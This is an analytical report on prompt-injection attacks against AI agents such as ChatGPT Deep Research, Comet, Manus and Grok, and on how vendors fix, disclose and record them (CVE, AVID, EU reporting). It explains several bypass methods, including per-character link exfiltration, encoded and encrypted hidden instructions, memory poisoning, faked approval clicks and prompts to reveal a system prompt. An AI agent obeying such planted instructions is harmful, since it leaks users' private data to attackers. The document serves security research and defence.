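
The fix that followed ShadowLeak was a sound rule that didn't go far enough. ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can read a user's Gmail. According to SecurityWeek, a malicious email told the agent that it had full authorisation, that the data was already public and that it should keep trying if it failed. Attacks of this kind had the agent add private data to the end of a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it had received them.

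Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the same firm got round this rule. The attacker's email supplies a web address for every letter and digit, and tells ChatGPT to spell out the secret by opening them one after another. To send "zoe", ChatGPT opens the addresses ending in z, o and e, in that order. This doesn't break the rule because ChatGPT opens each address without changing it.

The attacker also needs to know the order of the characters, so Radware made a separate address for each character in each position. A block of ten positions takes 260 addresses for letters (26 × 10) and 100 for digits (10 × 10). All 360 fit easily in an email that nobody is meant to read.

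The rule did slow the leak. An attacker who can add text to an address can send a whole paragraph in one request, while a choice among 36 addresses carries only about five bits (log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2). But any agent that can choose which of a stranger's links to open can leak information to the stranger through that choice. To stop the leak, the operator has to keep the agent from opening the stranger's links. OpenAI seems to have moved in that direction. Its second fix restricted ChatGPT from opening links that come from emails, with some exceptions, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a fairly weak source because it is a digest of press coverage. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not detail the fix.

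Another of OpenAI's rules had the same kind of gap. To keep attackers from combining ChatGPT's saved memories with connected accounts such as Gmail, OpenAI blocked memory in any chat that had already used a connected account. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memories first and open Gmail afterwards. A malicious file that the user shared just once could plant a memory telling ChatGPT to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message, and to follow the email's instructions.

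Radware reported all this on 26 September 2025, about seven weeks after the silent fix to ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September. Radware's timeline shows nothing more until 28 October, when Bugcrowd followed up with OpenAI because Radware had asked about progress. The fix came on 16 December.

### Blocking one way in

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an AI assistant that can act on web pages. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that an attacker could take over a user's Perplexity account by hiding instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account settings and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the code as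 a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to log in.

Chaikin and Sahib, who work at Brave, kept the fullest public record of any fix in this group:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw |
| 27 July | Perplexity makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| 13 August | Brave retests and the flaw appears to be patched |
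| 20 August | Brave publishes, then finds that the fix still doesn't fully stop this kind of attack |

The quickest fix in the group failed within a day, and the next one passed a retest by Brave, which had invented the attack. That retest showed only that the attacks Brave tried on 13 August didn't work. Perplexity's head of communications nonetheless said that "this vulnerability is fixed", PPC Land reported. Two months later, Brave found that instructions could also reach the assistant through screenshots. In a post on 22 October, Perplexity's security team called malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem.

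Before Perplexity launched Comet, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the assistant. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from Gmail. Perplexity therefore knew about this kind of weakness before Brave reported it, but the next variant still worked. Brave attributes this to Comet passing page content to the model without separating it from the user's request, which no patch for a single comment or screenshot would change.

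Attackers can also get past a defence by changing how they write the instruction. Manus, an agent that connects to Gmail, looks for malicious prompts in emails and warns the user. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs tried several encodings to disguise their text and succeeded with JSFuck, which writes JavaScript using only a few different characters. Manus decoded the text by running it, so the attacker's code executed on the agent's server. Manus warned the user about the email only after the code had run.

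Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and said that it is no longer exploitable. The announcement doesn't make clear how the flaw was fixed. A filter that only recognises JSFuck could be bypassed with another encoding, but a check before Manus runs anything that came from an email should last much longer. *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, published on the security blog Embrace The Red, had already shown in 2025 that a different injection could make Manus reveal the password to its development server.

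The attack on Grok in the table hides its instructions with encryption. A web page contains encrypted text along with the key. When a user asks for a summary, Grok decrypts the text and follows the instructions in it, which are to build a "decryption key" out of the user's personal data and send it to the attacker's address. A filter that scans the page finds only scrambled characters. Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa developed the attack. xAI learned of the flaw in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

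Asking the user for approval should work better than filtering because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but the approval step can also be flawed. The security firm Manifold found that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks, but doesn't check that a person made the click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that another browser extension can fake the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail. In November 2026, researchers used a web page to extract private conversations from Meta's assistant Muse without triggering an approval request, according to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* page. That was a laboratory demonstration, as Manifold's work appears to have been.

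Some of the late-2026 cases had a more ordinary cause: sandbox flaws. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode limits outside connections for people who handle sensitive data. Check Point bypassed it with pop-up windows, which the sandbox for web previews allowed to open outside its restrictions. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI patched this on its servers. ChatMate, an attack Rubrik found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also escaped from a sandbox. The sandbox had no internet access, but the machine underneath it did, and a bug in Microsoft's container software let the attack reach that machine. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports that Microsoft fixed it in April 2026, two months after Rubrik reported it, and paid Rubrik $48,000.

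Engineers can point to the faulty line in a bug like these and close it for good, much as McKinsey did with Lilli's database.

### Fixes that nobody announces

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025 without telling Radware, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ShadowLeak*. Radware, which was best placed to retest the fix, noticed it independently. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved only on 3 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

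It seems common for vendors not to publicise prompt-injection flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but did not publicise the flaws. The article accepts that prompt injection is hard to classify as either a bug or a model behaviour, but argues that a stolen password does the same harm either way.

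Vendors have some reason to stay silent about a fix, because attackers can learn from a detailed description what it doesn't cover. Radware's second attack began from that kind of knowledge about how ChatGPT treated links. But Radware worked out the rule without OpenAI's help, and a determined attacker could do the same. The usual argument for delaying publication, that customers need time to install the patch, doesn't apply when the vendor has already repaired its own servers. Silence also keeps customers from learning that they were exposed, and for how long, so they have no reason to check whether anything was taken.

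Customers may also have to clean up themselves. CoSnitch let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory, where they survived password changes and sign-outs. The security firm Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University. The only reliable way to remove the planted instructions was for each user to review and reset Copilot's memory, which most people never do.

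In the summer of 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a long series of prompt-injection attacks on AI products, with notes on how each vendor had responded. Willison found in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had fixed some of the flaws but left "an alarming number" unfixed after Rehberger reported them.

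## Vulnerability databases and what they record

Several public databases list injection flaws, although vendors often fix them quietly. The CVE list has a category for prompt injection, a non-profit collects failures of AI systems, and the European Union now requires companies to report some attacks. Each holds part of what a customer or an engineer needs, but none links the vulnerable prompt, model version and settings to the fix that worked.

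### CVE records and the category for prompt injection

The CVE programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people in different companies know they mean the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, funds it. By April 2026 it had about 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. There were 502 of them, including software makers such as GitLab and security firms such as VulnCheck.

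Besides the affected versions, a record usually gives a severity score out of ten and a weakness type from the CWE catalogue. Prompt injection has had its own type, CWE-1427, since 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the data from the developer's instructions.

In November 2026, one mirror of the Common Weakness Enumeration listed 29 CVE records of this type, fewer than one in 10,000 of all CVE records. Another mirror listed only 19, but its newest record dated from 15 October. Eight of the 29 records appeared between 20 October and 11 November, which explains most of the difference and suggests that the category is growing quickly.

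GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and developing code, published one of these records (CVE-2026-96893) in October 2026. In some versions, a logged-in user could insert text into the instructions of GitLab's AI agent, which might then run commands under another user's name. A GitLab employee found the flaw, and GitLab scored it 7.3. The record lists three ranges of affected versions and a safe release for each, so a customer running 19.3.2 can see that they are exposed and need 19.3.5.

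A record from November, CVE-2026-126767, describes a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. A logged-in user could tell the product's chat assistant to ignore its rules, and the assistant would reveal its system prompt. The record covers every version up to 1.0.0 and links to a published exploit, but it lists no fixed version for customers to install.

Neither record includes the model behind the product, its settings, the prompt version or an attack success rate. If OpsTree moved REMS to a more resistant model without changing the product's version number, the record would stay the same even though the risk had fallen. A new model could also make a supposedly safe version easier to attack.

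### Evidence of exploitation and fixes in the records

CISA adds its own assessment to many CVE records, including whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The possible values are "none", "poc" (someone has published a proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration) and "active". Of the ten CWE-1427 records with the highest CVE numbers, six are marked "none", four "poc" and zero "active".

This is weak evidence that attackers aren't using the flaws. CISA made all ten assessments within eight days of publication, which left little time for attacks to come to light, especially as victims rarely notice them. The value is useful mainly when it is "active", because an operator then knows to act immediately.

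Seven of the ten records list a fixed version. Two of the seven concern Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made tools for agents. One tool asks a person for consent before it runs Python code, but a crafted prompt could make an agent call it through a second tool with a setting that turned off the consent request. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5, in August 2026. In October it fixed another tool, which normally hides passwords and other secrets but could be made to show them by a crafted prompt. Users had to install version 0.8.6 and replace any credentials the tool could have exposed.

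Flaws like these suit a CVE record because the safeguard is in code. A new version that no longer lets a prompt change the setting protects every customer, whichever model they use. An operator who stops the forwarding attack by rewording the mail assistant's prompt has no comparable version to recommend, because the new wording might work with one model and fail with another.

The CWE-1427 label is also unreliable. One of the ten records concerns a Johnson Controls installer that an attacker can make load the wrong file. The record refers to a language model only in the name of the weakness, so the company probably chose the wrong label. VulnCheck has also filed indirect injections under CWE-1427, although they may belong under another label according to the catalogue. A count of CWE-1427 records therefore depends partly on who assigned the labels.

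Records can also arrive late. On 5 March 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Context7, which supplies coding agents with software documentation. The CVE record followed on 18 August.

### How many recorded flaws need a model

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) read the vulnerability records instead of relying on labels. They searched three vulnerability databases for the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 vulnerabilities after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then studied the descriptions, demonstration attacks and patches. Each labelled the vulnerabilities independently before the group settled disagreements.

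They judged only 116 of the 2,888 relevant to language models. In 75 of these, the flaw was in AI software but the attack didn't need a model to do anything. For instance, an attacker could run code on a computer by getting InvokeAI, an image generator, to load a malicious model file. The other 41 (1.4% of the total) needed a model's action as a step in the attack. The researchers divided them into five groups:

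| What the model does in the attack | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Writes code or an expression that the application runs | 20 |
| Writes a database query that the application runs | 7 |
| Chooses a tool or its inputs | 7 |
| Writes text that the application displays unsafely | 4 |
| Writes output that another part of the program handles unsafely | 3 |

The forwarding attack on the mail assistant would belong with the seven flaws involving tools.

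Four older types of injection and code-execution weakness account for 65.9% of the 41 flaws, so a search for only CWE-1427, the prompt-injection type, would probably miss most of them. This is partly because the study covers 2023 to 2025, and CWE-1427 did not exist at the start of that period.

Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 vulnerabilities were critical, the highest severity level. Their abstract and main text disagree on how much this exceeds the share for other vulnerabilities, so the raw share is the safer figure. It can't be applied to all prompt injections, because nearly half of the flaws in the study let a model's output run as code, which tends to receive a high severity score, and bounty hunters have reason to look for serious flaws. The study covers only open-source software, so it leaves out most of the attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot and other hosted products. The researchers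 also excluded cases with too little evidence, so 41 is a conservative count even for the components they covered.

### Testing automated repairs

Ma and colleagues next tested whether AI agents could repair the 116 flaws. They combined five repair agents with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5), giving 20 pairs. A repair counted only if it blocked several variants of the attack and left the software's normal functions working.

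On average, the agent-model pairs repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model in the attack, against about 37% of the other AI software flaws. The best pair, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 flaws that needed a model, and the worst repaired 3. Stronger models are now available, so these rates are probably out of date, and the kinds of mistakes the agents made are more useful.

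Among the failed attempts that produced a patch, 72.3% (339 patches) failed only one of the two kinds of test. Of these, 219 kept the software working but left it open to at least one variant of the attack, while the other 120 stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate function.

One example of the second mistake comes from LlamaIndex, a library for building LLM applications. An attacker could get the model to write a database command called ATTACH, which can create files on the server. The repair agent blocked all queries containing dangerous words, including harmless queries with "attach" in a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to block the action itself, however the query was worded.

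In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, the model could write web code that ran in a user's browser. The agent cleaned the text on the normal route to the screen but missed a second route that some messages took. The developers cleaned the text at the last step before display, where both routes meet.

The mail assistant's operator could make the same two mistakes. Blocking every email that contains "forward all messages" would stop some genuine mail, and checking only new emails would miss the attacker's text in an attachment or a saved note. Checking each message just before the assistant sends it covers every route by which that text could arrive.

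The tests started from harmful output that a model might produce after a successful injection, and checked what the surrounding code did with it. They never measured whether a live model would resist an injection. This made the tests repeatable, but they can't show whether a fix to the prompt, such as better wording, would keep the model from producing that output.

It is less certain why these flaws are harder to repair. The odds of a successful repair were about 42% lower than for the other AI software flaws, and adjusting for programming language, severity, year or type of agent one at a time hardly changed this. Adjusting for all the factors together shrank the gap to about 22%, and the researchers don't report whether chance could explain what remained. A simpler explanation is that these flaws need larger fixes. The developers' median patch changed 43 lines for flaws that needed a model,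 compared with 14 for the others.

### Whether a model can have a CVE record

Every record in the LiLCVE study concerns an application or a framework (reusable code that applications are built on). NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs should continue to be assigned to these and not to models.

NVIDIA divides proposed vulnerability records for models into three groups. The first describes faults in the software around the model, such as careless handling of users' sessions. The second describes tampering with model files or training data, which NVIDIA would leave mostly to supply-chain checks. The third describes properties that trained models share, such as memorising data or responding to adversarial text. NVIDIA argues that these properties don't meet the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a product that breaks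 a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

It proposes deciding each case by asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. For the forwarding attack, NVIDIA would answer no to both. The model continued text as it always does, and many other models could have followed the same email. The mistake was to give the same model strangers' text and a sending tool without a check between them.

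NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passes on unchecked queries. It makes an exception for models deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes their behaviour, because users can identify and replace the specific poisoned file. The law firm CMS also says the fault usually lies outside the model. With commercial providers, it says, indirect prompt injection typically arises when a company connects the model to emails, documents or web pages.

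One argument for recording how models behave is that customers can't otherwise track their exposure. Some models obey injected text far more often than others, and providers retrain them to resist it, as OpenAI did for Atlas. A company still using an older model is more exposed than one that has switched, but it has no public list to check. The CWE-1427 entry supports this concern by advising developers to repeat their tests whenever they adopt a new model or a model's weights change.

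NVIDIA argues that a CVE number should identify a separate, fixable weakness. Retraining makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't remove the weakness, so there is no safe version to put in the record. If every model had a CVE record, customers would learn only that language models are open to known attacks, which they could have assumed. This is a strong argument against using CVE numbers for ordinary model behaviour.

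NVIDIA wants applications to protect themselves with access controls and monitoring, but an operator can't judge how much protection is enough without knowing how well its model resists attack. A vulnerability record for the application exists only if somebody files one. A vendor that repairs its own servers has less reason to do so, although Microsoft filed one for EchoLeak.

A sensible division would reserve CVE numbers for applications and frameworks, with test results for models published separately. A customer choosing between two models could then compare how often a stated set of attacks worked on each, which is more useful than a list that marks both as affected.

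### Databases of AI failures

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the US non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, already accepts such test results. *What's New in AVID* (Majumdar, 2026) describes a rebuild that narrowed the database's scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI, including downloadable models, hosted assistants such as ChatGPT, developer tools and agents.

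The rebuild added 277 reports. Some repeat existing CVE records, some come from companies such as Wiz and Mindgard, and others come from automated scans. A scanner such as garak sends a model a large set of known attacks and logs which ones work. AVID's software can turn those results into records and can also draft a report from a single web address. This could help with the main difficulty of any voluntary database, that researchers rarely have time to fill in long forms.

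AVID calls the new entries "reports" and has stopped adding "vulnerabilities" for now, because researchers haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This is reasonable given NVIDIA's objections. A count of AVID entries therefore combines flaws that a vendor can patch with tendencies that no vendor has removed. A scan result may show that a model followed certain attacks on one date, but it doesn't show whether a particular product was exposed, which also depends on the product's own prompt, filter and tools.

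MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. AVID can import the case studies and label its own reports with ATLAS techniques. The labels help a security team see that two incidents involved the same kind of attack. Customers can't use them to find out which versions are affected, because ATLAS describes attack methods and does not track products.

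The LVE (Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures) project is an open repository in which each entry stores a prompt and the model it was tried on, so that others can repeat the test. That comes closer to what an engineer needs to reproduce an attack. But an entry describes a model tested by itself, so it can't show whether the mail assistant's approval step or filter would have stopped the attack, or which fix the assistant's operator chose.

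### Less detail from NIST

NIST's National Vulnerability Database copies every CVE record. NIST used to try to enrich them all, adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. In April 2026 it announced that it would routinely enrich only records that meet certain priority criteria (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

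Other records still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record.

Prompt-injection records could easily end up in the low-priority group. NIST has always prioritised flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, but none of the ten CWE-1427 records examined above shows active exploitation. Many concern small open-source projects, though flaws in a widely used product such as GitLab may qualify for priority under another criterion. For records that don't qualify, customers will depend on whatever the numbering authority wrote, including its choice of weakness type. Their scanning tools may also have more trouble matching these records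 to installed products.

Notes from an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July cover vulnerabilities in general. Participants reported that missing or inconsistent product identifiers led to false alarms and manual checking. Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys wanted CVE information to show how vulnerabilities combine into a path of attack. This would help with prompt injection, where stolen data often leaves through a second flaw.

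The forum was mainly about the growing number of people who use AI models to search for flaws, and the many duplicates and false alarms in the resulting reports. Participants mentioned prompt attacks only briefly.

The same concern has led officials to call for AI companies to join the CVE programme. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said in April 2026 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in it. Johannes Kaspar Clos of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told Infosecurity Magazine that he would welcome them as numbering authorities, and mentioned Anthropic because it had found vulnerabilities. As numbering authorities, they could assign CVE numbers themselves, potentially including for flaws in their own assistants and coding tools. They may not publish more of those flaws as a result, since companies can already ask others for a number and often choose not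 to.

### When the EU's reporting duty applies

The European Union now requires some vulnerability reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", including software and connected devices. The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and ENISA opened the platform for submitting reports the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

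Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available, and the one on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

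The news site Forkast interprets the Act as covering AI agents and attacks such as prompt injection, because the Act's definition of a product is technology-neutral. This interpretation seems reasonable but isn't official. Even if it is right, the duty wouldn't apply to every injection flaw.

The product has to be within the Act's scope, which is uncertain for some hosted services. The European Commission's non-binding guidance covers remote data processing. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Act applies to remote components that a product needs in order to work. The operator's servers are therefore probably covered if the mail assistant is a desktop program that relies on them, but the case for coverage is weaker if employees use the assistant only through a website.

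There must also be reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A flaw alone doesn't trigger the duty, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026). Most public prompt-injection cases would therefore fall outside this part of the duty, because researchers demonstrated them and nobody found a victim. The forwarding attack would qualify, because a stranger received three of an employee's private emails.

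An event can also qualify as a severe incident if, for example, it harms a product's ability to protect sensitive data or lets malicious code run. The platform will eventually accept voluntary reports of other flaws and near misses from researchers and companies, but it doesn't yet.

The deadlines start when the manufacturer, after a prompt assessment, is reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred. Suppose the employee reports the strange message at 9:00 on Monday, and the engineer establishes at 15:00 that an injected email caused it. The early warning is then due by 15:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 15:00 on Thursday. The operator should keep its own record of the starting time. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) warns that the platform launched without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, and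 that its countdown doesn't match the legal deadline.

The last deadline is harder to apply to prompt injection. The operator can switch off the sending tool on Monday, which is a mitigating measure, but a permanent code change might take three weeks. If the 14 days run from the first measure, the final report would be due before the operator finished the repair.

These reports go to a national computer-security response team and normally to ENISA, so they won't directly give customers a public list of attacks. ENISA adds fixed vulnerabilities to a European database. It must also prepare a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028, but it doesn't have to publish it. An early warning must include the product's name and version, but it doesn't have to identify the model or the prompt.

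### A usable record for the mail assistant

A useful record would describe the whole combination that the attacker exploited. The table shows what the mail assistant's operator could write, using invented details, and whether CVE records usually contain that information.

| Field | Example | In CVE records? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and title | A unique number; "Email can make the assistant forward private mail" | Yes |
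| Exposure | All customers, 12 January to 9 June 2026 | Version numbers instead of dates |
| Prompt | Versions 14 and 15, with the hash of each | No |
| Model | The provider's exact, dated model name | No |
| Settings | Temperature, search settings and filter version | No |
| Tools | Reads all mail; sends mail without approval | Sometimes, in the description |
| Way in | Text in an email from outside the company | Usually, in the description |
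| Attack text | Kept privately and shared with trusted testers | Often a link to a public exploit |
| Success before the fix | 12 of 200 tries with version 14; 3 of 200 with version 15 | No |
| Exploitation | Active; one victim found in logs going back to 12 January | One of three values, without the search behind it |
| Fix | Since 9 June, code blocks sending until the employee approves | Usually only the fixed version |
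| Success after the fix | Sent without approval in 0 of 200 tries; the model still tried to send in 3 | No |
| Customer action | Check sent mail; change any password that was forwarded | Sometimes |
| Next test | On any change to the prompt, model, settings or tools | No |

Customers never see the assistant's prompt versions, so they would use the dates to work out whether they were exposed. An administrator could search the company's sent mail for that period. The prompt versions and hashes are for the operator's own engineers, who need to know exactly what they tested.

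Each success rate includes the number of tries, because a rate based on only a few is weak evidence. The two figures after the fix show the model's behaviour separately from the code's. In this example, the model still occasionally obeys the email, but the code stops the message from being sent. An engineer who later wants to remove the approval step because employees find it annoying would see what it prevents.

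The "exploitation" field should explain how the operator looked for victims. "One victim found in logs going back to 12 January" is much stronger than "one victim known", which might mean that nobody checked. If the operator keeps logs for only 30 days, it should say so.

Publishing the attack text would help people copy it, so the operator could publish the rest of the record and share the text only with trusted testers. This makes the record harder for outsiders to verify. The model's name may also be sensitive, because some operators don't disclose which provider they use, but without it other companies using the same model couldn't learn anything about their own risk.

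This record would meet NVIDIA's main condition, because it belongs to an application and identifies a fix that customers can rely on. It would also give other users of the model a measured result, but only for one email and one set of instructions, so they would still have to test their own products.

No existing database requires an operator to supply all of this, and an operator that has already repaired its servers gains little by volunteering it. Business customers could ask for such records in their contracts, as they might already do with data breach notices. They would also need to ask for updates, because a record that was accurate on 9 June will be out of date once the provider retires the model.

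## Testing a fix before release

A release test for a security fix has to show that the attack now fails and that the product still works for everyone else. The second part is easy to get wrong. The mail assistant's engineer compared versions 14 and 15 on 200 stored emails and still released a version that left colleagues' requests out of the summaries.

### How one edit affects different tasks

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) measured what happens when a developer adds sensible-sounding advice to a prompt. Commey tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three kinds of task: extracting data from a text and returning it as JSON (a strict format that other programs can read), answering questions from supplied sources with citations, and following instructions about the form of an answer. Each kind had 30 cases, and a case passed only if the answer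 met every automated check.

Commey compared a plain prompt with four edited ones. The mildest edit, a short wrapper about following instructions, changed almost nothing. Of the other three, one added generic rules after the task, another added a full "improved" system prompt, and the third added general guidance worded to avoid conflicting with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed with each prompt.

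| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Data extraction | Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answers with citations | Llama 3 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Answers with citations | Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions about form | Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions about form | Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

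The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 and cut its citation score from 26 to 9. A developer who tested only extraction would have released the rules. The same rules made Llama slightly better at citations, so testing one model wouldn't have shown how they affected the other.

Only the largest of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A score of 26 out of 30 is compatible with a true pass rate of 70% to 95%, and 9 out of 30 with 17% to 48%, so Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is real for cases like these. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because Commey generated half of the citation cases from templates, and they may resemble each other. The citation check also looked only for a citation marker and certain expected words, so a correct answer without its marker failed. The experiment is good evidence that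 a reasonable edit can badly damage an unrelated task, but not of how often this happens.

### When the scoring changes

An earlier run of Commey's extraction test had the opposite result. Llama passed all 20 cases with the plain prompt and 90% with the improved one. The most likely reason for the reversal is a change in the pass rule, because the later run normally failed any answer with other text around the JSON.

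*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Yuchen Zhu's paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests how small changes to a prompt's wording affect whether models follow a required format. The prompts asked models to answer in three fixed sections. When the prompt stated this format explicitly, the judges found the structure broken in 8 of 48 judgements. When the prompt only implied it, they found it broken in 34 of 48, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. Some other small wording changes preserved the format better than the original did, so engineers can't assume that every edit makes a prompt worse.

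The judges were three language models, each scoring answers from the other two companies' models. Two judges probably scored each answer, so the 48 judgements may cover only 24 answers.

Zhu then changed the judge's prompt but kept the same answers. ChatGPT scored eight of Gemini's answers and marked all of them as broken with the first judge prompt, but none with either of two later ones. The mean score rose from 0 to 8 and then to 10. These eight answers came from the group with the implied format, so some of the 34 failures probably reflect the first judge prompt and not the answers. A short program that checked for the three sections would have given the same verdict every time.

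Changing the judge's model can change its verdicts more than changing its prompt. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), language models judged research papers for acceptance. Deleting one calibration sentence from the prompt raised the share of accepted papers by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Without that sentence, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%.

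The mail assistant's engineer should therefore score both the old and new prompt versions afresh with the same judge model and judge prompt. If today's score for version 16 differs from last month's score for version 14, the difference could come from a change in the judge. To detect such changes, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-scored answers and having the current judge rescore them from time to time. Changes to the product can't affect those answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, this method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

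### Harmless requests that a defence blocks

A security fix makes the model or its filter reject more text, and some of that text will be harmless. The most detailed measurements of this problem concern filters. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a filter that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The filter wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts chosen from public collections because they touched on subjects such as security or system prompts.

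A filter like this scores each prompt and blocks those above a threshold the operator chooses. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on three filters, and no threshold on any of them cut false alarms on those 872 prompts to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95. In one run, the filter gave about a third of the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so these errors were not borderline cases. Training on harmless lookalikes nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but most remained on prompts from outside.

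In the same study, simple keyword rules, the usual emergency measure, caught only 3.5% of the attacks and flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts.

Shire and Kim designed these prompts as a stress test, so an ordinary inbox would produce far fewer false alarms. The number would be higher at a company whose IT department writes about the assistant. Other filters do much better. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several models with at least four billion parameters flagged none of 125 harmless prompts, 50 of which were deliberately difficult. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two filters raised no false alarms on *NotInject*, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, while another flagged up to 10.6%.

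The operator's settings can matter as much as the filter. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compared two open-source tools that run the same classifier. LLM Guard, whose threshold is fixed at 0.92, flagged 12.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Vigil, whose threshold the operator can set, flagged 1.4% of them at 0.999 and still caught 96.8% of the attacks. Raising the threshold worked here, probably because the harmless prompts were ordinary requests to a document assistant and looked less like attacks than Shire and Kim's did.

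Training a model to resist injection can make it refuse harmless requests that come late in a prompt. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. After training with a defence called StruQ, Llama 3 refused the second question 90% of the time, up from 4% before the training, but refused the first only 6% of the time. The attack often came late in the prompt in the training examples, so the model seems to have learned to reject whatever comes last. A mail assistant with this fault might summarise the first email and ignore the second.

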